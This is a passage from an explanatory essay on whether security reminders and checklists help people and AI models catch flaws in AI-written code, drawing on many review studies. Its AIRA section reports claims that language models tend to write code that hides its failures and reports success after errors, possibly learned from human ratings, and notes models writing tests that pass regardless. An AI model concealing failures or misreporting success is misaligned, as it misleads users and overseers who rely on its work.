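where *p* is the share of changes that are flawed. In the example, that is 99 × 0.10 / 0.42, or about 24. Changing the inputs changes the answer a great deal:

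| What changes | Extra flaws caught | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 | 99 | 24 |
| Only 1 change in 1,000 is flawed | 0.4 | 100 | 238 |
| 50 changes in 1,000 are flawed | 21 | 95 | 4.5 |
| False alarms rise only from 5% to 6% | 4.2 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Detection rises only to 33% | 2.1 | 99 | 47 |
| Detection rises only to 33% and false alarms only to 10% | 2.1 | 50 | 24 |

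The last two rows describe different ways a reminder can wear off. If reviewers stop reading it, its benefit and its downside both shrink. It would be worse if reviewers kept writing security comments out of habit without looking any harder.

### How often reviewers mention security

Reviewers don't discuss security much in practice. In *A security perspective on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) took three random samples of 385 comments each from 2014 reviews of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. They found 4, 2 and 5 comments about security, or 11 out of 1,155, which is about 1% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5% to 1.7%).

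*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) reports on four projects from OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities. The researchers searched for review comments containing security-related keywords and read all 20,995 matches. Only 614, about 3%, were about security.

These figures don't measure the share of changes that are flawed or how often reviewers detect the flaws, so they can't support the 1% assumed in the illustration. Reviewers might seldom mention security because the code is mostly safe or because they aren't thinking about it. Either way, a reminder could get them to discuss it much more often.

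More comments would not necessarily mean safer code, though. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 proposed changes and found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This may be because difficult files get more comments and also have more bugs. Still, a team that judged its reminder by the number of security comments could easily be wrong about whether the reminder made its code safer.

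### What reviewers caught and missed at Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. All came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. The researchers found the reviews that caught a defect by searching for comments with security keywords and checking them by hand. They found the reviews that missed one by tracing security bugs the project had later fixed back to the reviews that had approved the faulty code.

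The researchers collected the two groups separately, so we can't conclude that reviewers catch 516 out of every 890 flaws. The comparison is more useful for showing which flaws tend to get through.

| Type of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it | Share caught in this sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to shut down or release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
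| Race condition, where the result depends on timing | 73 | 10 | 88% |
| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can recognise from a few lines and miss those that can be found only by running the code or understanding more of the program. The missing check in the invoice example is the second kind of flaw. A general reminder might not help much with such flaws, since a reviewer also has to know where else to look.

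The way the researchers found their cases probably exaggerates the contrast. Their keywords included the names of dangerous functions, such as "strcpy", but not "validate", so they could have overlooked reviewers who asked for better input checks. And if a reviewer misses a dangerous function that never causes trouble, it won't appear among the later security bugs.

Di Biase and colleagues' earlier study of the Chromium browser had results partly similar to those from Chromium OS. Reviewers missed command injection, a failure to check input, in seven reviews and caught it in none. But they caught only six buffer overruns, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and missed 18, while reviewers at Chromium OS caught most errors of this kind.

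Paul and colleagues also found that the number of directories a change touched was the best predictor of whether reviewers caught the flaw. Reviewers missed it more often when a change touched more directories. Those who had done more reviews in the past were also less likely to catch it. The researchers suggest that busy reviewers may be tired or rushed, which would matter even more if AI gives them more code to review. But the researchers counted all the reviews a person had ever done on the project, not their workload that week. The most experienced reviewers may also miss more flaws because they get the hardest changes.

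Longer reviews caught more flaws, although this could be because a review stays open while the author fixes whatever the reviewer found.

Reviewers were much more likely to catch a flaw when the change was labelled as a bug fix, which is the most relevant result for reminders. The odds ratio was 4.55, so if reviewers caught half the flaws in other changes, they would catch about 82% in bug fixes. The label may make people more careful, as the researchers suspect. If so, a short label can work in daily review, not only in an experiment. But bug fixes may contain different types of flaws, and the researchers did not adjust for this in this analysis.

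All these reviews took place before AI agents were writing much code. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) identified 675 security-related changes among more than 33,000 that AI agents had submitted. They found that projects accepted many that had flaws. Rejections were often due to inactivity or missing tests.

### Reminding people only about risky changes

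Paul and colleagues suggest that software could predict which changes are most likely to contain vulnerabilities and label them "security critical". A team could show its reminder only on those changes. Reviewers would see it less often, and when they did, they would know that the software had flagged the change.

The earlier illustration shows why this could help. Suppose the team flags 200 of its 1,000 changes, and these include eight of the ten flawed ones. If the reminder works as before, reviewers catch 3.4 more flaws, compared with 4.2 if they saw it on every change. But they raise only 19 more false alarms instead of 99, or about six for each extra flaw caught. The benefit depends on how well the team chooses, because picking 200 changes at random would still produce about 24 false alarms for each extra flaw.

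A simple rule based on visible facts about each change might be enough. It could flag any change to code that handles logins, permissions or user input, where the Chromium OS reviewers missed many problems. It could also flag changes that touch many files. Rahman and colleagues found that each extra file lowered the odds of any one file getting a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%.

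However, reviewers might treat unlabeled changes as safe, and two of the ten flawed changes in this example have no label. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more flaws with targeted reminders than with constant ones, or how much less attention they give to unlabeled changes.

### A separate look for security

Another option is to have someone read risky changes a second time, only for security. That person would have no other task to distract them but could still miss a lot. Di Biase and colleagues describe a study by Edmundson and colleagues, who hired 30 developers to look for security problems in a web application. The developers did not find every problem, and the more experienced ones did no better.

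Di Biase and colleagues suggest involving more than two reviewers, because 39 of the 71 Chromium reviews in which someone raised a security concern had more than two. But they didn't report how many reviewers took part when nobody raised one, so we can't tell from this figure whether extra reviewers helped. At Chromium OS, the number of reviewers made no significant difference.

Research on visual search is also inconclusive about whether a second reader would help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a second searcher reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in some experiments but not in others. None of this research tests a second reader whose only job is security, which would be worth trying on the few changes where a flaw could do the most damage.

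### Planting flaws on purpose

As a more unusual remedy, many countries require airports to use a system that projects fake guns and explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test, and screeners who miss too many must take more training.

In one experiment, Becker and colleagues tried something similar with 32 students, who searched screens for a T or an O among similar shapes. The students found 68.0% of the targets normally and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra screens with known targets and showed them the answer afterwards. False alarms did not rise significantly. In an earlier experiment, Wolfe and colleagues grouped the extra targets into short bursts, which also helped but increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

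Most other remedies have done less well. Becker and colleagues report that making people wait before answering didn't eliminate the problem, and that showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at didn't help.

The planted targets had to resemble the real ones. When every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. So if a team planted only outdated hash algorithms, its reviewers might get no better at spotting missing permission checks.

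The students also saw many planted targets, with 50 for every 250 ordinary screens in the first experiment. At that rate, a team with 1,000 changes would need 200 planted flaws. Even 20 would take work to write and, more importantly, to remove before the code went into use. *Towards better code reviews* (2023) describes a tool that lets authors add artificial bugs to a change on GitHub and scores reviewers on how many they catch. Its developers report promising results, but they tried it with only eight people.

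A team could at least plant flaws to check whether its reminder still works. Asking the reviewers would be less reliable, since Fregnan and colleagues found that the order of files affected which bugs people caught, though participants generally didn't think it did. But to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the detection rate from 54% to 33%, the team would need to plant about 90 flaws when it introduced the reminder and another 90 later.

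## Does it matter that an AI wrote the code?

A line that hashes passwords with MD5 is equally unsafe whether a person or a language model wrote it, and the reviewer's job is the same. For a single recognisable flaw, the findings from experiments on human-written code should therefore apply fairly well. They apply less well if models make different mistakes from people or produce so much code that reviewers have to hurry, or if nobody on the team can explain the code. Reviewers might also read code differently when they know a model was involved.

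### Failures that look like success

Suppose a model writes this function, which removes a former employee's access to a company's records:

```python
def revoke_access(user_id):
    try:
        permissions.delete(user_id)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not revoke access")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

If the database is down, the function logs the error and still reports success, so the administrator thinks the former employee is locked out when they aren't. A test with a working database would pass. The code also looks careful because it catches and logs the error, so a reviewer could truthfully answer yes to the checklist item "Are errors handled?"

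*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) argues that language models are especially prone to writing code that hides its failures. Training may teach them to do this, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their output, and people tend to rate a program that crashes below one that runs and returns something.

Parris tested whether the pattern exists by running an automated scanner on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 files written by people, matched by programming language and size. The scanner checks for signs of hidden failure, such as errors that a program catches and then ignores.

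| Language | Serious findings per AI file | Serious findings per human file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.68 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| Python | 0.29 | 0.13 | 2.3 |
| TypeScript | 0.32 | 0.22 | 1.4 |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.8 |

Some findings may not be mistakes, because some programs are meant to carry on after a failure, and Parris doesn't report how many findings were real problems. A few files can also distort the averages. In an earlier comparison of 600 files, one file accounted for 22 of the 32 serious findings in human-written TypeScript. In the larger comparison, the scanner recorded more error-handling failures in AI files (263 against 185) but more problems with background tasks in human ones (96 against 80).

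Even if models do hide failures more often, training on people's ratings may not be the reason. Comparing models before and after that training would test this, but Parris leaves it to future work. Parris also states that the scanner doesn't detect security vulnerabilities, so the figures aren't vulnerability rates. A hidden failure can still become a vulnerability, as it does in `revoke_access`.

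Models also write vulnerabilities of familiar types. *Broken by Default* (2026) used software to prove that pieces of code from several models were vulnerable, then had each model review its own code for security. The models recognised 70 of the 89 vulnerable pieces. A checklist could probably name any flaw that a model can recognise on a second look. However, the study could include only flaws that its software could prove, which favours precisely defined flaws over ones like a missing rule about who may see an invoice.

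AI-written code may also look tidier than human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) describes AI-written code as often compact and regular, and advises reviewers to look for more than excessive complexity. A reviewer who takes neat code as a sign of careful thought could easily approve `revoke_access`.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 158 of them described AI-written changes as harder to approve than human ones. Of those 158, 46 said that AI-written code could look convincing and still be wrong, and 43 mentioned needless complexity, duplication or hard-to-maintain code. Both complaints could be fair if models write more functions than necessary, even though each one is neat.

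### More code and nobody to ask

A model can write a code change much faster than a person can check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies of how AI-generated code gets reviewed. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated changes got no review at all. When people did get involved, they often steered the AI agent instead of independently checking its work.

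Extra rounds of review could mean that the code has more flaws, or that reviewers find it harder to get a satisfactory answer. Either way, they take time. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week for 20 changes, or 30 minutes each. If AI doubles the number of changes but not the reviewer's time, each change gets 15 minutes. A five-minute checklist would then take up a third of the review instead of a sixth, while a one-sentence reminder would still take only seconds.

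More code also means more missed flaws, even if reviewers stay as good at finding them. In the earlier example, reviewers with a reminder checked 1,000 changes, ten of which were flawed. They caught 54% of the flaws and missed 4.6. With 2,000 changes and the same share of flaws, they would miss 9.2. If hurrying also cut their detection rate to 45%, they would miss 11.

Reviewers can also lose access to the author's reasoning. One practitioner told Rahman and colleagues that "there's no author intent to appeal to". If a colleague wrote `revoke_access`, the reviewer can ask why it reports success after an error, and the colleague may remember a reason or realise there isn't one. Someone who asked a model for the code may never have thought about it.

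The person who requested the code might not be a sceptical first reviewer, either. In 2023, Perry and colleagues published an experiment in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Rahman and colleagues report that those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Assistants then were far weaker than today's, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how many flaws AI-written code has now. People could still be overconfident about code they didn't write, and better models might make this more likely, but testing that would need a new experiment.

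### What an AI label does to reviewers

Reviewers might check code more carefully if they know a model wrote it, so a label saying so could work as a kind of reminder. Three experiments from 2026 tested how people respond to such labels, but none measured whether reviewers found more flaws.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. People wrote all the original code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some parts as written by a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw the same code with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

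Participants looked at labelled code for longer, mostly when it was complicated. The label added about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line piece and about five seconds (33%) for a six-line piece with nested conditions. It made no meaningful difference for very short code.

The researchers measured thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between pauses. Short jumps suggest reading line by line, and long ones suggest skimming. The label didn't change the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

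But the measure doesn't capture everything most people mean by thoroughness. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes jumps of the same length and may still notice more the second time. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. The extra time could have been useful, or the reviewers could have spent it puzzling over code that was fine.

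It is also unclear how much of the extra time came from the words "AI-generated", because the label highlighted the code and included a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, some by checking whether the code matched it. Reviewers might also give more attention to a human-written function if it were highlighted and came with a description of its purpose.

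The researchers planted faults in all four files but chose not to count how many people found them. They told participants that they wouldn't assess their performance.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, used a much larger group and a subtler label. In late 2025, 447 engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four short pieces of code, producing 1,788 reviews. A sentence in the description stated either that the author had used AI to help generate the code or that they hadn't. The researchers also varied whether the author appeared to be a junior or very senior engineer.

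The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome, including ratings of the code's security and the number of comments reviewers left. Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, so the label may have seemed unremarkable. Some may not have noticed it, and the researchers didn't check this directly. In optional written feedback, reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about labelled code and 7 of 236 about the rest, so at least a few had seen the label.

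Reviewers rated the same code as slightly less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it (P = 0.026), but they didn't leave more comments on it. Reviewers might therefore trust AI-written code more when a senior engineer submits it under their own name, although the experiment found no sign that the effect of rank depended on AI use.

Three of the four pieces of code contained a total of eight planted bugs. Butler and colleagues report how many comments reviewers made but not how many of those comments identified a bug. Someone could presumably get that number by rereading the comments.

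In the third experiment, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told participants that a person had written one fix and AI the other, and let them switch. In fact, GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other. The analysis covers 93 people because the researchers excluded those who withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks.

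Participants switched in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when told that AI had written the chosen fix, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when told that a person had. Some people evidently switch whenever they get a second chance, so the AI label accounts for about 20 of the 32 switches. Nearly all of the difference came from the students. The 14 professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases with either label, which is too few cases to show whether professionals are less biased.

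All the fixes worked, so switching was neither a mistake nor an improvement. The experiment shows that some people prefer code they think a person wrote, but not whether this preference would help them reject a bad fix.

A fourth experiment addresses the question more directly. According to Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code changes, some of them wrong, each labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically clear effect on their decisions, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. In a smaller study with 28 participants, Tang and colleagues found that developers checked and repaired code differently when they knew a model had written it, and did better on some measures of performance.

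An AI label is a doubtful substitute for a security reminder. It may make reviewers warier, but it doesn't specify what they should look for. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, 20 of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. The other 12 looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI concentrated on readability and style, while those who didn't concentrated on logic errors. The label may have little more effect than the request to take the review seriously had in the experiment by Braz and colleagues.

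Khojah and colleagues suggest that companies should specify how to check AI-written code instead of just telling people to be extra careful. Many projects have rules that don't specify this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, and that 74% of those policies required human involvement. A project can meet that requirement even if the reviewer doesn't know what to look for.

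### What reviewers say they need

*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed practitioners from 31 countries, asking the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes, about 65% said they start out trusting AI-written changes less, and 61% said they need more evidence before approving them.

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
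|---|---|---|
| I approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I approve once I can reason through every critical case | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If I can't verify part of the change in time, I block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| I ask for clarification about difficult logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
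| I rewrite some of the difficult logic myself to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| I stop reviewing if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents use tests more with AI-written code but are less willing to treat them as a reason to approve a change. This makes sense if a model wrote the tests too. A model that wrote `revoke_access` might also write a test that checks only whether the function returns "ok", and that test would pass even if the function removed no one's access.

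Respondents said they rely more on their own reasoning when an AI wrote the code, which favours the view that security review is a matter of judgement. This also makes the shortage of time worse, because reasoning through every critical case is about the slowest way to review code. Respondents chose about three methods on average for checking difficult logic, whether an AI or a person wrote the code, so they are replacing some checks with others.

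Before starting a review, they still most often wanted a clear statement of what the change is for, though fewer people chose this for AI-written code (47.7%, compared with 70.3%). The share who wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated and which a person had edited rose from 11.7% to 35.6%, and the share who wanted a statement that someone can explain and maintain the change rose from 16.3% to 33.9%.

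The last two would make good checklist items for the person submitting the code, who can answer them at once. They resemble the surgical checklist item in which everyone in the room gives their name and role. The reviewer would learn from the answers whom to ask about a flaw, though neither answer would reveal one directly.

Of the 158 respondents who described AI-written changes as harder to approve, only 15 mentioned security, safety or compliance when explaining why, while 64 said that AI misses the context of the project. This fits the idea that even wary reviewers may need a prompt to think about security. But the question didn't ask about security, so those who didn't mention it may still think it important.

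What people say about their reviews may also differ from what they do. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment thought they were more thorough than the researchers' measure suggested, and the Microsoft engineers rated code the same with or without an AI label. The survey may have exaggerated the contrast by asking about the two kinds of code side by side, and one question asked directly what makes AI-written changes harder to approve. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also found that reviewers want a limited scope, evidence of testing and a responsible owner, but it seems to draw on the same 239 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

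### A checklist made for AI-written code

The scanner that Parris used is based on a list of 15 checks designed for AI-written code, called AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit). Instead of asking whether the code works, the list asks whether the code is honest about failing. Put as questions, some of the checks are:

- Does the program report success after an important step has failed?
- Can it lose records needed for an audit without anyone noticing?
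- Can a setting or an override switch off a safeguard?
- Do the tests cover failures as well as normal use?

Reviewers mark each check as pass, fail or unknown. For a fail, they must give the file and line and describe the problem, which is harder to do carelessly than ticking a box. `revoke_access` would fail the first check in the list above and a separate check for errors that the program catches and suppresses. Parris notes that these two failures often occur together.

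The "unknown" answer is the list's most useful difference from the one Braz and colleagues tested, which allowed only "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". A reviewer who can't tell whether another part of the program handles a failure can choose it instead of guessing. Parris warns that unknown doesn't mean safe. In code that enforces important rules, it should count as a fail until someone has checked. This discourages hurried reviewers from marking everything unknown, but with a long list it could hold up a lot of harmless code.

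The scanner can automate 13 of the 15 checks, at least roughly. For the other two, a person has to check whether separate pieces of code that should follow the same rules still do, and whether someone can trace the program's output back to its source. Both may require reading a large part of the program.

Parris reports three studies, all of which tested the scanner on files. The first scanned six business systems and produced 4,120 findings in 1,643 files. Those systems came from the environment where the idea for the list arose, and the scan included no human-written code for comparison. The other two studies compared AI-written and human-written code. Nobody reviewed code with the list in any of the studies, so there is no evidence that it helps people catch more flaws.

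It wouldn't replace a security checklist either. None of the 15 checks covers out-of-date hash algorithms or whether a customer is allowed to see a particular invoice, so the MD5 line and the original invoice code could both pass.

### The experiment nobody seems to have done

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested whether a checklist or a security reminder helps people find flaws in AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues call for controlled studies that compare AI labels with better supporting evidence, such as tests tied to the project's requirements, and measure how many defects reviewers find. Those studies would be valuable, but they wouldn't show whether a checklist adds anything to a reminder.

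A direct test could reuse the design by Braz and colleagues with changes that models wrote. Security engineers would first identify the flaws, and the researchers would then randomly assign reviewers to receive no instruction, a reminder, a checklist, or both. They would also need to include changes without flaws and count false alarms, because reviewers who distrust AI might object to a lot of harmless code. To separate the effect of the code from the effect of knowing its source, they could tell only half of the reviewers in each group that a model wrote it.

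The choice of flaws would matter as much as the instructions. If the account of why reviewers miss flaws is right, a reminder should help them catch MD5 about as often whether a model or a person wrote the line. It might help much less with `revoke_access`, because a reviewer looking for security problems could mistake its error handling for an ordinary reliability issue. A checklist question about whether the function can report success after failing would direct reviewers to the mistake, and most programmers could answer it from the six lines on the screen. Quiet failures are therefore a good place to look for a case where a specific checklist item works better than a general reminder.

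## Giving the checklist or the reminder to an AI

Checklist items with definite answers are the easiest to automate, so a team could have machines check those and leave reviewers the questions that take judgement. It could put the items in the prompt before a model writes the code, or have a scanner or a second model check the code afterwards. Most experiments on these approaches used AI-written code, so their findings are direct evidence about such code. But they mainly measured the code, and few studied the person who still has to approve it.

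### Which items a machine can answer

Scanners, programs that search code for possible problems, do well on checklist items that only require finding a name. They can flag MD5, or `strcat`, a C function that joins two pieces of text without checking that the result fits in memory. Other scanners compare the packages a program installs with databases of published vulnerabilities.

Scanners do badly when finding a flaw depends on arithmetic. A C program often decides how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of items by the size of each one. If the result is too large, it wraps round to a small number, and the program later writes past the end of the space it reserved. In *Broken by Default*, a solver (software that searches for an input that triggers a specified fault) proved flaws in 90 of 250 pieces of AI-written code, many of them overflows like this. Six widely used scanners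 caught two of the 90, both because the code also used `strcat`. The researchers founded the company that makes the solver, and they counted only flaws it could prove, so the comparison favors the solver. Even so, whether a multiplication can overflow is a yes-or-no question, and a team that relied on these scanners to answer it would usually have missed the flaw.

Language models can check more kinds of item, but they have trouble when the rule isn't in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small sets of Python functions with one planted bug each. In one set of five, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular business, such as how an insurer charges for part of a year. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how easily a reader could infer the rule. One function used a flat tax rate when the rate should have risen with income,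 which was detectable from the arithmetic alone. In other cases, the AI reviewer raised a plausible concern that wasn't the planted bug.

| Item | What can check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No MD5 for passwords | A scanner | Whether to allow an exception |
| No installed package has a published vulnerability | A dependency scanner | Whether the program uses the vulnerable part |
| No memory calculation can overflow | A solver | Whether someone has told it which faults to look for |
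| Users see only the records they should | A test or a model, once someone has written down the rule | What the rule should be |

AI models often approve bad code, even when they could work out the answer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a popular framework for building websites. All the changes passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and how much effort it was told to make. In 315 reviews of correct changes, they rejected the change 27 times, or about 9%.

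The largest model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted fewer wrong changes at high effort (45%) than at low effort (67%), and its reviews cost about nine cents each on average. The researchers told the models not to reject code on security grounds, so these percentages don't measure how well the models detect vulnerabilities. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

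### One list of requirements, 400 applications

Giving the checklist to the model that writes the code could prevent some flaws from reaching a reviewer. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this with specifications for 100 web applications, from a page that greets a visitor by name to systems with several user roles. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, built each application twice, once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and once without it.

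The paragraph opens with a general instruction to follow OWASP's best practices and then lists nine more specific ones, such as hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2 and keeping secrets out of the code. The instructions are effectively a checklist for the writer of the code instead of the reviewer. Andročec then ran the same set of scanners on all 400 applications.

| | Without the paragraph | With it |
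|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.2 | 13.2 |
| Findings per application, Codex CLI | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Declared dependencies per application, Codex CLI | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code, total | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about dependencies, total | 198 | 344 |

The rate of findings with the paragraph was 0.65 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.71), after adjustment for agent, programming language and application complexity.

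Nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit any of these findings. Most of the improvement was in things a scanner can easily detect from outside, such as missing security headers and cookie settings. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and retested many of the methods. It found that security methods reduced scanner findings far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. A one-third drop in findings could therefore mean a much smaller drop in real vulnerabilities.

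The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of dependencies (packages of other people's code that an application installs), partly because the agents treated irrelevant items as work to do. Twenty of the specifications for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on a server, described applications with no users or accounts. Among 38 comparable pairs of applications built from these specifications, 36 of the versions built with the paragraph declared a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 of those built without it. A human reviewer would mark a question about session cookies "irrelevant" in a few seconds, but an agent may build the sessions, so tailoring the list could matter more for agents than for people.

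More precise items might have avoided many of the dependency warnings. The paragraph named bcrypt as a method but left the choice of package to the agent. Twelve Node.js applications used only packages that don't need extra build tools, and none of them had a high-severity warning. The other 67 that needed packages of this kind averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings each. Andročec noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and the agents chose the packages, so more precise items are worth testing but aren't an established remedy.

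No group of applications got only the opening instruction about best practices, so the experiment can't show whether the nine specific items did more than a general reminder would have.

### General reminders for models

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. The researchers took 70 vulnerabilities from real AI-written applications, went back to the point before each one appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times with each set of instructions and checked whether the flaw returned.

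| Added to a short request | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 of 210 (26%) |
| "Review your changes" | 50 of 210 (24%) |
| "Write well-structured code" | 48 of 210 (23%) |
| A file of reusable security guidance | 25 of 210 (12%) |
| "Ready for production" | 23 of 210 (11%) |
| Detailed technical instructions | 96 of 210 (46%) |

The words "ready for production" did as well as the security file. They don't mention security, but they may work like a reminder by changing what the agent is trying to achieve. Asking the agent to review its changes hardly helped, much as most people still missed the flaws when asked to take a review seriously. The detailed instructions made things worse, and the researchers think this is because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgement. Each row counts every flaw three times, so the figures are less precise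 than they would be with 210 separate cases.

General reminders have worked less well in other tests. *BaxBench* (2025) is a set of 392 tasks in which a model builds the server side of a web application. Andročec reports that a generic security reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not other models. In *Broken by Default*, a security instruction reduced the share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The instruction included a specific request to guard against integer overflow, but memory allocation flaws remained about as common. The models in that test were much less capable than those of late 2026.

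The hardest tests involve adding features to existing software. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability. All the agents got a general security reminder. The agent that completed the most tasks, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of them, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. Naming the exact type of weakness to avoid, the equivalent of a perfectly tailored checklist, raised the 11.8% to 15.1%. Nearly three-quarters of the working solutions were still insecure.

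Newer models do much better on SusVibes. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1, when instructed to follow security best practices, produced working code for 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code for 37.4%. So 57% of its working solutions were still insecure. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, leaves out some unfairly strict tasks and gives no credit for solutions the model remembered from training, so these scores aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

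Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that the best of six agents wrote working, secure code on 25.1% of 450 tasks when security wasn't mentioned. The agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy, as in the example of the shop's invoices.

Andročec suggests that security requirements help most when an agent builds an application from scratch, because the agent then chooses the default settings. In an existing project, someone has already chosen them, and the remaining flaws depend more on the program's logic.

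### Requirements that fit the task

Specific items seem to help models most when they suit the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that in a Python test, guidance about relevant weaknesses led to safe code 90.8% of the time, compared with 40.1% for guidance about randomly chosen weaknesses. Similarly, the students who diagnosed simulated patients benefited from a list only when it included the right disease.

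In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) used software to pick requirements from a security manual based on each task's description. With Claude Opus 4.5 on 28 BaxBench scenarios, the share of working solutions that resisted every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). A prompt that named the exact weaknesses in the tests did about as well, at 85%.

However, the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18, because the stricter code failed more ordinary tests. In one case, the code required passwords of at least eight characters, so it failed a test that used "pass1". Rejecting that password is arguably better, but someone has to decide what the application should accept. Farinha also wrote the manual, and outside experts haven't reviewed it.

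### Models that miss what they can recognise

The models in *Broken by Default* flagged 70 of the 89 proven flaws in their own code when asked to look for vulnerabilities. This resembles the result for reviewers who knew MD5 was unsafe but didn't think about it until someone mentioned security. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes a similar pattern in coding agents. Those that wrote working but insecure code were less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for hidden security risks. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of prompting GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the most promising was to have the model criticise its own code and then improve it.

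The self-review figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because every piece of code in the test had a flaw. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, and one of the five models did flag all 17 of its pieces. Without some sound code in the test, we can't tell whether the models recognized the flaws or were just inclined to call code vulnerable.

Models also respond differently from people when asked to write secure code. In the password experiments, many more people wrote secure code when asked to. The models in *Broken by Default* improved only slightly when asked, although they could recognise most of their proven flaws afterwards. The flaws were different in the two cases, so the gap may be due as much to memory arithmetic as to the models.

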